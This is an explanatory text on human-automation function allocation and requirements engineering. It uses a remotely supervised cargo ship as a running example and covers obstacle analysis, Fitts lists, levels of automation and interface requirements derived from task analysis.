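First drafts of goals tend to be too ideal, because their writers assume that everyone and everything behaves as intended. Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed obstacle analysis to correct this, and *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000) is their main paper on it. An obstacle is a condition that is consistent with what is known about the domain and, combined with that knowledge, makes a goal false.

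The simplest way to find an obstacle is to negate a goal. For the nuclear operator, this produces "the operator pushes block when the plant is not entering start-up or cool-down" and "the operator forgets to reset". In this plant, the pressure during normal start-up and cool-down never exceeds a value called "Permit", so anyone who pushes block above that pressure is making a mistake. The engineers therefore shift some of the operator's responsibility to the software, which now ignores the block button above "Permit" and enables safety injection automatically when the pressure rises above that value.

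Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that this solution is only partial. The check catches mistakes at high pressure, when injection is less urgent. Below "Permit", the software still responds to the block button, so if a real leak has lowered the pressure and the operator pushes the button by mistake, the software will override safety injection when the plant needs it.

For the cargo ship, the negated expectation is that the alarm sounds and the operator is not in control 30 seconds later. To find possible causes, the analyst lists what taking control depends on and negates each item. The operator must be at the desk, notice the alarm, understand which ship it concerns, and have a working link to the joystick. The possible causes are then that the operator is away, is busy with another ship, is controlling the wrong ship, or has no working link to the joystick.

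The method includes several tactics for resolving obstacles. The designer could prevent one of them by forbidding the operator to supervise a second ship during arrivals, or could give the task to another agent, such as a second operator. The fallback state is a way to mitigate all of them at once, and it requires a new goal for the software:

Alarm ⇒ ◊≤30s (OperatorInControl or Fallback)

Letier and van Lamsweerde's pattern for goals with deadlines, Bounded Achieve, turns this into a trigger condition. If the software works in steps of one second, it must start the fallback when 29 seconds have passed since the alarm with neither the operator nor the fallback in control. At 5 knots the ship travels about 77 metres in 30 seconds, so the designer must also ensure that it has this much room. EMSA's reviewers report that DNV GL's 2018 guideline for autonomous ships recommends a similar measure,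 though without the logic: a time-out whenever a function waits for a remote operator, so that the function does not hang.

The new goal has obstacles too. The wind may be too strong for the ship to hold its position, or the operator may take the joystick in the last second and find that the ship has begun to stop itself. The designer has to decide how many times to repeat the analysis, based on how likely and how serious the remaining obstacles are. Van Lamsweerde and Letier compare the technique to building fault trees in hazard analysis.

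The same procedure also identifies the case where the sensor shows 4 knots when the ship is doing 7, which negates the expectation that the measured speed is close to the true speed. No alarm sounds, so neither the operator nor the 30-second limit helps. A designer could add a requirement that an independent system compare the sensor readings with a speed calculated from satellite positions and raise an alarm if they differ by more than half a knot. The degraded scenario in the concept of operations did not lead to this requirement because its writers had imagined a failure that the software detects.

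### How far to trust the proofs

Letier and van Lamsweerde require the conditions on a set of operations to be complete, consistent and minimal. They are complete if they guarantee the goal, consistent if software can satisfy them all at once, and minimal if they demand no more than the goal does. The two researchers proved each pattern correct once, with a verification program for most patterns without deadlines and by hand for those with real-time limits. Engineers who use a pattern do not have to repeat its proof.

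The patterns seem to cover most goals that people write. Letier and van Lamsweerde adapted some of them from an earlier catalogue, whose developers found that 92% of 555 published specifications matched one of its patterns. A consulting company had used related patterns, for refining goals, in over 15 industrial projects, but Letier and van Lamsweerde had tried the patterns for deriving operations mostly on case studies from the literature. These results suggest that the patterns are usable, but do not measure whether engineers who use them miss fewer requirements than engineers who write scenarios.

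Building the model of goals, agents and variables also takes work, and proving a derivation without a pattern is tedious and easy to get wrong. If a pattern fits only roughly, the engineers have to adapt the result and check it again. But the formal notation is optional, so a project could use diagrams and plain language for most goals and reserve the logic for those where a mistake would be dangerous. The patterns can also serve as informal checklists, which may be their most practical use on a small project.

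Researchers have tried to automate some of this work. *Learning Operational Requirements from Goal Models* uses inductive learning, in which a program generalises from examples, to derive the conditions on operations. More recent work uses language models. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) is about generating goal models, and *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) evaluates language models on several requirements tasks. For a safety-critical design, overall accuracy would matter less than how often a language model omits something like the condition on "stop slowing", because reviewers can correct a badly worded requirement more easily than they can notice a missing one. If the goals are in temporal logic, a verification program can catch that kind of omission, whether a person or a language model made it. The program cannot check whether assumptions about the physical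 world are true, such as the assumption that an aircraft's wheels always turn when it moves along a runway.

Language models can also be agents that need requirements. *4D-ARE* (2026) argues that methods such as KAOS do not transfer directly to them, because these methods treat failures as exceptions and assume that agents behave consistently, while a language model's behaviour is probabilistic. The criticism is partly fair, since the basic logic has no probabilities. But KAOS has always included human agents, who are also inconsistent, and obstacle analysis exists because agents sometimes behave unexpectedly.

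The more serious weakness is that KAOS includes few assumptions about what a person needs in order to do a task. It describes operators, sensors and software in the same way, by the variables they monitor and control. In the proof, an operator with the ship's speed on one of twelve screens "monitors" the speed, even without having looked at that screen for an hour. The definition leaves out attention, fatigue, workload and misunderstanding. The analyst can add these as obstacles, but has to think of them first. Van Lamsweerde and Letier note that obstacle analysis can be complete only relative to the known facts about the domain. For the cargo ship, those facts include how people behave when they supervise automation, which a software engineer may know little about.

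The proofs also do not determine whether the navigation system or the operator should be responsible for slowing the ship. A designer could prove either assignment correct if the expectations hold. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe the support for choosing between such alternatives as highly limited. They suggest combining qualitative judgement with numerical estimates of risk, cost and performance, but caution that reliable failure probabilities may be hard to obtain.

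## Dividing functions between operator and automation

Even after proving that either the navigation system or the operator could slow the ship, a designer still has to choose between them. Engineers call this choice function allocation, and many projects make it only by default, leaving the operator with whatever the computer does not do. Mitchell's *Task-Analytic Models of Human Operators* reports that designers, when asked what the operators are for, often answer that they are there to do whatever makes the system work, which is not a testable requirement.

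### Comparing people with machines

The oldest method is to ask whether a person or a machine does the job better. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared people with the machines of the time in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which advised a US government board on the future of air traffic control. Their comparison became known as the Fitts list.

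| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
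| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who follows the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people. On the cargo ship, software would keep the speed below 5 knots, because this is routine work, and a person would decide how to respond to a sailing dinghy that keeps changing course.

Some of the left-hand column is out of date. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, that is, derive general rules from examples, but machine learning now does this. Fitts and colleagues expected such changes and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build. Knee and Schryver raise the more practical objection that even where the statements are true, it is hard to turn one such as "people reason inductively" into a design decision.

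The Fitts list has nevertheless persisted. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) cite a 1997 review in which it was still the most widely used allocation technique. They defend it as a simple scientific theory that correctly predicts what designers automate, starting with routine tasks. This is little help to a designer, because predicting what engineers usually do does not show that they were right to do it. Fitts later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

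The rest of the 1951 report is less dated than the list. Fitts and colleagues concluded that monitoring is one of the worst tasks for keeping a person alert, and that human tasks should be active and interesting. They proposed that machines should generally monitor people, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. On the ship, software could similarly reject a joystick command to exceed 5 knots in the harbour, unless the operator deliberately overrides the limit to avoid a collision.

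### Levels and stages of automation

Fitts and colleagues also distinguished four possible roles for people, from none to doing most of the critical tasks with better equipment. While studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank developed a finer scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

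The middle of the scale matters most for requirements. At level 5, the computer carries out its chosen action only if the operator approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. If the navigation system proposes slowing the ship and the operator does not answer, the ship keeps its speed at level 5 but slows down at level 6. A designer might therefore choose level 6 for slowing down and level 5 for speeding up, so that the ship always takes the lower speed when the operator does not answer.

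Organisations that certify ships have published their own scales of automation, and the same label can mean different things. According to EMSA's review, a person normally cannot intervene in a function at the top level of DNV GL's scale, but can always take control under Bureau Veritas's "full automation". DNV GL uses "human in the loop" both for functions that need a person's approval and for those a person can only override. A requirement that cites a level should therefore also state what the operator can do and what happens if the operator does nothing.

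Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave each of the four stages of a function its own level of automation. The ship's software might acquire and analyse speed data entirely by itself (level 10), choose a new speed that the operator can veto (level 6), and then change the thrust and report that it has done so (level 7). A designer choosing between such combinations first considers their effects on the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

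It is less clear that these models predict how operators will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in real life. EMSA's reviewers cite Endsley for the opposing view, that levels help designers explain the available options to other people. It seems safer to use levels to describe an allocation than to treat them as evidence that it will work.

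### A procedure in stages

Nuclear designers compare people and machines as one step in a longer procedure. IEC 61839 covers both the analysis and the assignment of functions, and BSI, the British standards body, lists it as applying to new and renovated control rooms. *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) is a similar guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Utilities can also use its method to examine existing assignments.

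Knee and Schryver summarise four rules that Price and colleagues drew up for the nuclear industry. The rules show the logic in its simplest form, and they work as follows when applied in sequence to the ship's arrival in harbour.

**Mandatory allocations.** Designers start with the functions that policy, safety or security already assigns to the operator or the automation. The MASS Code requires a human master with the means to intervene, so a person must be able to overrule the navigation system. Other allocations are mandatory for physical reasons. If the link to shore fails, only software on the ship can start the fallback. Software must also enforce the operator's 30-second limit, because an operator who has collapsed cannot report it.

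**Comparison of performance.** For each remaining function, designers estimate how well a person and the available machine would each perform it, and plot the two estimates on a grid. Unlike the Fitts list, the grid can show functions that both do well or both do badly. For example, a person and a computer can both compare the ship's speed with the limit, but neither may be good at spotting a kayak in fog through the ship's cameras. When both do badly, the designer should change the design, perhaps by adding a thermal camera or keeping the ship out of the harbour in fog, because giving the job to whichever is slightly better would not make it safe.

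The estimates have to measure what matters for the function. Fitts and colleagues cite tests in which disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting their aircraft after seeing the instruments. A ship at 5 knots travels about 4 metres in that time, so human reaction time is a weak reason to automate its speed control. A better reason is that operators find it difficult to stay attentive through hundreds of uneventful arrivals.

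**Cost.** If performance does not determine the choice, designers choose the most practical and cheapest option. For the ship, this would favour assigning one operator to several vessels. Cost comes third in the list, but it is often the reason for the project. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants* (Kovesdi, 2022) presents automation as part of what existing US plants need to remain economically viable.

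Finally, designers look at the tasks left to the operator. The rule covers the operator's alertness, accurate mental model of the system, sense of having some control and need to have their work valued. On the ship, the first three steps leave the operator to watch the speed, respond to alarms and talk to the harbour master. The operator mostly watches, and the other tasks tend to come at the same time, because a fault that stops the ship in the channel will also make the harbour master call.

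The designer can then give some work back to the operator, such as planning the approach with the harbour master and setting the target speeds before the ship arrives. Software could do this too, but an operator who has made the plan knows what the ship should be doing at each point. Mitchell's operator function model can help with this check. This diagram links each of the operator's activities to the events that trigger it and shows which activities may overlap.

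These rules put the designer's judgements in a sensible order but do not replace them. Price and colleagues concluded that a general method for allocating functions is impossible, and that designers have to revisit the allocation throughout the project.

### An allocation for the harbour

EMSA's format lists the agent that performs each control action, then any agent that supports or supervises it. The table below shows an example allocation for controlling the ship's speed in the harbour.

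| Control action | Performs | Supports | Supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read speed and position | Navigation system | Operator, by marking a faulty sensor as out of use | Independent speed monitor |
| Compare speed with the limit and the distance to the quay | Navigation system | Collision-warning software, by supplying distances to other vessels | Operator |
| Choose how much to slow down | Navigation system | Propulsion and motion control system, by reporting the available thrust | Operator |
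| Change the thrust | Propulsion and motion control system | Navigation system, by sending the command | Independent speed monitor |
| Decide whether to continue after a fault | Operator | Navigation system, by showing stopping distances and waiting areas | Fallback software |
| Control the speed by joystick | Operator | Propulsion and motion control system, by converting joystick movements into thrust | Collision-warning software |

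Filling in the last column exposes weak points. The fallback software can detect whether the operator has responded within 30 seconds, but not whether the decision was good. If the quality of the decision matters enough, the designer needs a second person or software that can check it. EMSA's reviewers distinguish supervising a system, which can rely largely on alarms, from supervising a function, which requires the operator to follow its steps closely. The operator's entries in the table involve supervising functions, so a single "system healthy" light would not be enough.

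### How automation changes the work

The Fitts list and the staged procedure both assume that designers can move a function from a person to a machine without changing it. De Winter and Dodou discuss two well-known criticisms of this assumption. In 1963 Jordan argued that people and machines are complementary and should not be compared. He reasoned that if engineers describe a person's work in the terms they use for machines, they can in principle build a machine that does it better, and then they have no reason to keep the person.

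In 2002 Dekker and Woods criticized the same assumption, calling it the "substitution myth", a term from 1997. They argued that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses. When designers exploit a strength of computers, they create new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They recommended that designers ask how to make automation a good team player instead of asking who does what.

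Once software controls the ship's speed, the operator no longer orders changes in thrust. Instead the operator has tasks that a captain on the bridge did not have in this form: understanding how the software sets the speed, recognising when it is using a bad reading, and deciding when to take over.

Parasuraman and colleagues also accept that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it, so the dispute is mainly about whether allocation is still worthwhile. De Winter and Dodou object that theories of complementarity are hard to test and do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function. Their objection is fair, since someone must eventually decide which computer can command the thrusters. But the criticism of allocation shows that an allocation is unfinished until the designer has added the new work it creates.

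Functions can be allocated by interdependence, which means asking what assigning a function to the operator or the automation requires of the other. Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021), in *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity*, did this for an automated cell that inspects aircraft parts. They spent 43 hours with 12 inspectors, broke the inspectors' work into functions, and held four one-hour sessions with design engineers to decide which functions the cell could perform.

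Cabour and colleagues list seven functions, of which they made two automatic, left one to people and divided four between people and automation. The inspection cell cannot read serial numbers engraved on the parts, so inspectors type them in. It can detect almost all minor defects but has difficulty with combinations such as erosion along an edge, so inspectors check those areas. An inspector also validates the result of one of the "automatic" functions, calculating how many more repairs a part may have. A table that listed only who or what performs each function would have missed these tasks. Cabour and colleagues describe the allocations as hypotheses and had not yet tested them in simulations of the work.

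### Measuring an allocation

Designers can also calculate some of the effects of an allocation before building anything. EMSA's reviewers adopt five requirements from Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014). Each agent must be able to perform each of its functions individually, and all of them together. The teamwork between agents must be feasible, and the allocation must suit how the work changes over time. Designers must also choose the allocation deliberately, having predicted its effects.

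The second requirement is easy to overlook when each function is reviewed separately. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to assess a fault and 15 seconds to answer the harbour master. Either task fits within the 30-second limit, but together they take 35 seconds. A workload measure that adds up tasks along a timeline would reveal this.

Feigh and Pritchett's measures also include coherence and mismatches between responsibility and authority. An allocation is coherent if each agent's functions belong together, so that agents do not constantly have to wait for one another. It would be less coherent if the operator compared the speed with the limit but the software chose the new speed, because the two would have to exchange information at every change. A mismatch arises when one agent has the authority to act and another is responsible for the result. In the harbour table, software performs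 four of the six actions, so there are four mismatches if the operator is also the ship's master and therefore responsible for all six. Each mismatch creates monitoring work. The speed monitor does some of this work, but the master remains responsible if the monitor fails.

To compare whole allocations, Knee and Schryver suggest a method by Meister that gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weighted scores. The result can hide a serious weakness. In this illustration, the designer scores two options out of 10:

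| Criterion | Weight | One ship per operator | Three ships per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Manageable workload | 0.2 | 8 | 3 |
| Low cost | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 7.1 |

The second option has the highest weighted total because it is cheap, although its workload may be unmanageable. Options should first be checked against minimum standards for safety and workload, and only those that meet them should be compared by weighted total.

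### An experiment with a lunar robotic arm

*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared two ways of dividing the same job between operator and robot. In the experiment, 16 people collected simulated Moon rocks in virtual reality. Under manual control, they moved a robotic arm with a joystick throughout. Under supervisory control, they looked at a rock or a destination and pressed a button to confirm it, and the robot did the rest.

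The experiment also varied the precision of the task and the participants' other work. In the coarse task, a rock could go anywhere on a platform 30 centimetres square, while in the precise task it had to go in a particular 10-centimetre square. Participants either had no other work, acknowledged routine audio messages, or distinguished between two emergency alerts and pressed the matching button. Each participant completed all 12 combinations, moving three rocks in each.

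| Measure | Manual control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Average distance from the target's centre, coarse task | 7.50 cm | 6.29 cm |
| Average distance from the target's centre, precise task | 2.43 cm | 4.12 cm |
| Successful placements, coarse task | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Successful placements, precise task | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |
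| Self-reported workload (0 to 100) | 32.54 | 18.26 |

Supervisory control was much faster than manual control, and nearly three-quarters of the time saved came from grasping the rocks. In the coarse task, emergency alerts also slowed participants less under supervisory control, by an average of 7.1% compared with 20.2% under manual control. He and colleagues found no difference in how accurately or quickly participants responded to the messages. In the precise task, however, supervisory control produced twice as many failures, 18 compared with 9.

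Supervisory control was more accurate in the coarse task, but this means little in practice because participants could put the rock anywhere on the platform and always succeeded. The result for the precise task matters more, but its cause is uncertain. The supervisory method combined autonomous movement with pointing by eye, and the eye tracker could be wrong by up to a degree. A more accurate way to point might have reduced the method's disadvantage. Joystick users could also correct the arm's position until they released the rock, while the robot simply went to the chosen point.

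Other features of the experiment favoured the automation. The simulator gave the robot the exact position of every rock, which a real robot would have to estimate. The participants were aged 21 to 29, and the sessions did not test how well people supervise a robot over months.

The eye-tracking data support Dekker and Woods's argument that automation changes the work. Under manual control, participants spent 32% of their viewing time on the end of the arm and 20% on the platform. Under supervisory control, the figures were 8% and 39%. Participants had largely stopped following the movement and were watching where the rock would go. An interface designed for joystick control would therefore emphasise the wrong part of the scene for a supervisor.

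He and colleagues conclude that designers should allocate control by task, with the robot doing routine movements and the operator able to take over for precise ones. Their results support allocating the ship's approach and docking separately, as its concept of operations already does. They do not show that a person should dock the ship by joystick, since an automatic docking system may measure the distance to the quay better than an operator can judge it on a screen. They also did not determine when control should pass between the robot and the operator. On the ship, this handover would be another control action, with its own row in the allocation table.

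## Interface design: from the operator's work to requirements

An allocation table can assign the operator the decision whether to continue after a fault without specifying what the operator has to see to make it. Interface designers begin with that question, and derive requirements for displays, alarms and controls by studying the operator's work.

### The human-centred design cycle

ISO 9241-210, the standard for human-centred design, arranges the activities introduced earlier into a cycle of understanding the context of use (the users, tasks, equipment and surroundings), specifying requirements, designing and evaluating. If a prototype does not meet the requirements when users try it, the designers return to whichever activity needs correcting. For example, if remote operators miss a speed warning because they are talking to the harbour master when it sounds, the mistake may lie in the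 description of their work, which a louder warning would not fix.

In a remote operations centre, the context of use can change within seconds. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), which uses berthing in a port as its example, describes modes that range from passive monitoring to active remote control. Interventions also vary. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), the system may propose a solution that the operator approves or rejects, or it may detect a problem but have no solution to propose. An interface that works well for approving proposals could be useless when there are none, so designers have to describe each case separately.

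*Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle for the new control system of the particle accelerators at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory. The team interviewed 15 control room operators and then people in 21 other roles. The team used the operators' answers to build a task analysis with five steps: learning the current state of the accelerators, monitoring the beam, finding the machine responsible for a problem, diagnosing what to change, and changing it.

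Some of the requirements came from particular complaints. One operator said that two people often adjust the same machine without realising it, and the guide now requires the system to prevent this. Operators also had to work out when the weather was affecting the magnets, so the guide now calls for a notification of any condition, internal or external, that may affect performance. An engineer working only from a diagram of the accelerators could easily miss both problems.

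### From goals to information

Goal-directed task analysis is a more systematic way to find out what operators need to know. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, divides the goals into subgoals, and lists the decisions that each subgoal involves. For each decision, the analyst asks what information the operator needs at each of the three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and projecting. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) uses the resulting list both to design the interface and to measure whether its users have the awareness they need.

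Seafarers have taken part in such analyses. Sharma reports one based on interviews with seven experienced navigators. *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) applies the method to docking in areas where ships must take a pilot.

The crewless cargo ship's overall goal is to reach the berth safely, and one subgoal is to keep a safe speed in the harbour. An analysis of this subgoal might produce three decisions.

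| Decision | Perceive | Understand | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ship slowing down enough? | Speed, position, thrust | Whether the ship is responding to the slow-down command | Speed on crossing the harbour limit |
| Is the speed reading reliable? | Readings from each source, and their age | Which reading disagrees with the others | Whether automatic control can continue if another sensor fails |
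| Should the operator take over? | Alarm, state of the link, who or what has control | What the ship will do without an answer | Time left before the fallback state, and room left to stop |

The right-hand column is the easiest to neglect, because no sensor measures what will happen next. A designer can turn the table into interface requirements by choosing the most important entries and adding a test for each. The numbers here are again illustrative.

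| Interface requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| IF-1: In the slow zone, the display shall show speed over the ground from both sensors and from satellite positions, and shall mark any reading more than 2 seconds old | Engineers interrupt each source in turn and time the marking |
| IF-2: When one reading differs from the other two by more than 0.5 knots, the display shall enable the operator to identify it within 10 seconds | At least 19 of 20 trained operators do so in a simulator |
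| IF-3: From 300 metres before the harbour limit, the display shall predict the ship's speed on crossing it to within 0.5 knots | At least 95 of 100 simulated approaches meet this margin |
| IF-4: After an alarm, the display shall show who or what controls the speed, which fallback state comes next, and how many seconds remain | Testers freeze the simulator and blank the screens, and at least 19 of 20 operators know all three |

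IF-2 and IF-4 are requirements on the display, but their tests measure how people perform. This makes them more demanding than a requirement to "show" something, which a designer could satisfy with small grey text in a corner. The tests are still fairly weak evidence, because a group of 20 would pass about one time in 20 even if only 78% of all operators could identify the faulty reading.

Interviews can also correct a requirement that looks reasonable. A navigator would probably point out that some speed sensors measure speed through the water, which differs from speed over the ground whenever there is a current. In a one-knot current, comparing the two would set off the half-knot alarm even if every sensor were working. IF-1 therefore specifies speed over the ground.

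After listing the information operators need, designers still have to decide how to display it. *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring* covers a similar job, watching a ship's engines from shore. It concludes that operators must combine many separate pieces of information to understand and predict the engine's state, and that displays should help them do so while staying simple and explainable.

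### Displays based on the limits of the work

Goal-directed task analysis depends on the decisions that operators can describe. Cognitive work analysis, developed by Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues, starts instead from the limits any operator must work within. Its five stages examine the system under control, the tasks, the strategies for doing them, how people and machines share the work, and the skills people need. These stages yield information needs, alternative strategies that the interface should support, and requirements for teamwork and training.

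The main tool of the opening stage is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at five levels. For the ship's speed in harbour, it could look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Bring the cargo to the berth without harming people, ships or the quay |
| Abstract function | The ship's momentum, and the distance it needs to lose it |
| Generalised function | Propelling, slowing, holding position |
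| Physical function | Thrusters, power supply, speed sensors |
| Physical form | Where the thrusters are, and the shape of the channel and quay |

As in a hierarchy of goals, moving down explains how something happens and moving up explains why. The most important addition is the second level, which contains physical laws and priorities. A list of tasks covers only the situations its writers thought of, but a ship with a given speed and braking force needs the same distance to stop whatever has gone wrong.

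An ecological display shows such relationships so that the operator does not have to calculate them. If the ship loses 0.02 metres per second of speed every second, the earlier figure for braking, its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by 0.04. This is about 165 metres from 5 knots and 324 metres from 7 knots. The display could draw this distance as a band on the chart ahead of the ship. If the band reaches the quay, the operator can see that the ship is going too fast.

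The band is accurate only if the sensor is. If the ship is doing 7 knots and the sensor shows 4, the band will be about 106 metres long, and the display will reassure the operator even though the ship cannot stop in time. A second relationship, between speed and distance covered, can reveal the error. At 7 knots, the ship covers 216 metres in a minute, but at 4 knots it would cover only 123. If the display marks both where the ship should be and where it is, the marks will move apart even if nobody wrote an alarm for this fault. This assumes that the position is right, so an ecological display needs the same independent sources as IF-2.

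The hierarchy takes longer to build than a list of decisions, and it does not produce "shall" statements by itself. A designer still has to specify, for example, how accurate the stopping distance must be and how soon it must update when the wind rises. Building it is most worthwhile for functions such as slowing and docking, where unforeseen faults could be dangerous and physical limits determine what the operator can do.

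### Making each party observable, predictable and directable

Coactive design focuses on what people and machines need from each other. Johnson developed it with colleagues including Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, who wanted robots to work more like teammates and less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines. It extends the idea of interdependence to optional help, because even a person or machine that can perform a task alone may do it better with support from the other.

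The analyst divides a task into the capacities it requires and lists them in an interdependence table. For each capacity, the analyst judges whether the performer can do everything alone, can do it all but not reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. The analyst then judges whether the other party could make the work more efficient, could make it more reliable, must help, or cannot help. If the performer needs help that nobody can give, the designer has to change the system. If help is optional but would improve reliability, the designer has to decide whether to support it.

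From each useful combination, the analyst derives requirements of three kinds. Each party should be observable, so that the other knows what it is doing; predictable, so that the other can plan around it; and directable, so that the other can influence it. An illustrative table for the ship might include these rows:

| Capacity | Performer | Other party | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a false speed reading | Navigation system: not fully reliable | Operator could improve reliability | Observable: the navigation system shall show which readings it is using |
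| Decide whether to continue after a fault | Operator: needs help | Navigation system must supply stopping distances | Predictable: the navigation system shall show what it will do if it receives no answer |
| Slow the ship | Navigation system: can do it alone | Operator could improve efficiency by planning ahead | Directable: the operator shall be able to lower the target speed without taking the joystick |
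| Respond to an alarm | Operator: not fully reliable | Fallback software could improve reliability | Observable: the operator shall acknowledge the alarm before starting to assess the fault |

The last row applies to the operator, who presses an "acknowledge" button to give the fallback software evidence that someone is awake and at the desk. The row on slowing gives the operator an option between watching and taking over. An operator who sees a ferry ahead can ask for 3 knots and leave the thrusters to the software. A function tree or a list of sensors and controls might omit both, since the ship can complete the task without them when everything works.

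### Catalogues of requirements

Designers can start each analysis from published general requirements. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) searched the research literature for guidance on how automation should work with people. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, published the result as the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. The guide contains 139 general requirements for systems under nine themes, including observability, predictability and directability. A tenth theme contains 23 statements about the design process.

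McDermott and colleagues designed the list to be adapted. An interviewer meets with at least three to five experts in every role, for about 90 minutes each, and asks questions such as what information they would want from the automation while it works. Analysts sort the answers by theme and use them to make the general requirements specific. For example, the requirement that an operator can redirect the automation's tasks becomes, for an automated telescope, a requirement that the operator can intervene when the telescope starts to close its dome.

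The guide warns that its requirements may contradict one another, because no single system needs them all. One requirement forbids automation from hindering an operator who considers it necessary to exceed normal operating limits. One of the guide's statements for designers advises them to consider giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. Either could apply to the harbour speed limit, so a designer who copied both would still have to decide whether the automation should let the operator exceed it.

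*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, July 2026) is a newer catalogue, mainly for checking what a specification has left out. It sorts 361 requirements into six categories and 21 subcategories, using 14 standards, reports and papers chosen from 72 possible sources. Five experts reviewed the scheme. The researchers then collected another 448 requirements from 19 new sources in six fields, including aerospace, healthcare and manufacturing but not shipping. They could place 412 of these (92%) in an existing subcategory, and the other 36 fitted only a broad category.

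The new collection had very few requirements about what happens when normal operation ends.

| Subject | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a failure | 11 | 1 |
| Starting or restarting the system | 4 | 3 |
| Overriding or shutting down the system | 11 | 4 |
| Limits of a decision aid | 3 | 0 |

Mavridou and colleagues conclude that designers consistently underspecify these situations. The second collection supports this better than the first, which had more requirements on failure recovery than on making the robot's data available. The choice of sources also matters, because nine of the 19 were papers from a single conference on human-robot interaction, and someone writing about one feature of a robot has little reason to specify how to restart it. Other subcategories, such as entering a safe mode, also cover part of what happens after a failure.

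Even so, the subcategories make a useful checklist. None of the harbour requirements so far specifies how the ship leaves its fallback state. The entry on restarting could prompt a designer to add that the navigation system shall not resume the approach until the operator orders it to. The entry on decision aids suggests another requirement. If the software detects a problem but has no solution to propose, it should make this clear at once, so that the operator does not wait for advice.

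Fermilab's style guide, dated August 2025 and posted online in May 2026, contains 100 numbered requirements for a single organisation. Of these, 26 are general principles and 74 concern particular elements such as colour, navigation and alarms. Hill and colleagues plan to revise the guide at least once a year, using feedback from operators and tests of prototypes. Programmers can apply its requirements more directly than MITRE's, but a shipping company could borrow fewer of them.

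### When the operator's job does not exist yet

All these methods rely partly on people who already do the work. But few people have supervised a crewless cargo ship from shore, and a captain's account of docking may include things that a remote operator will never experience. On the bridge, navigators can feel the ship's motion and hear its engines. *Regulatory Requirements on the Competence of Remote Operator* calls this awareness "ship sense". It lists the ship sense that navigators use to get information and rates how much of it a remote operator would lack.

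Comparing the remote operator's work with a captain's work on the bridge raises specific design questions. If a captain recognises a thruster fault by its vibration, the designer can ask whether the remote operator needs a vibration reading, a sound channel or an automatic diagnosis. The comparison is less useful for tasks that captains on a bridge have never had to do, such as deciding which of three ships to help first.

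Goal-directed task analysis offers a partial answer, since goals change less than equipment. A ship will need to stop before the quay no matter who controls it. McDermott and colleagues recommend describing the planned system to experts in enough detail that they can imagine using it, then asking what they would want from it. They also advise designers to treat the design as a hypothesis about how people will work, and to revise it when tests prove it wrong. Asking people to imagine a new job is a weak substitute for watching them do it, so most of the evidence has to come from the tests.

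Someone also has to translate observations of current work into functions for the new system, and Cabour and colleagues acknowledge that this step remains unclear. They break a task into the functions it requires. When an aircraft inspector finds a nick in the upper area of a part, for example, the system must be able to detect a defect, classify it as a nick, and recognise which area it is in. This gives engineers functions to discuss, but another analyst might divide the same task differently.

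### Turning good advice into a test

Many interface requirements are too vague to test. In *Mission-oriented situation awareness information requirements of submariners*, Wang, Yu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for not defining items of information precisely. An entry such as "traffic situation" could mean the position of the nearest ship or the intentions of every vessel in the harbour.

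Fermilab's guide has the same difficulty. A few of its requirements set numerical limits, such as a maximum delay of 0.2 seconds for real-time responses and a minimum text size of 9 points. Others require displays to support "rapid perception and comprehension" but don't specify how rapid. The main text suggests that common tasks should ideally take no more than three interactions, but the index of requirements reduces this to "a minimal number of steps". With such vague wording, a developer and an operator could reasonably disagree about whether a display complies.

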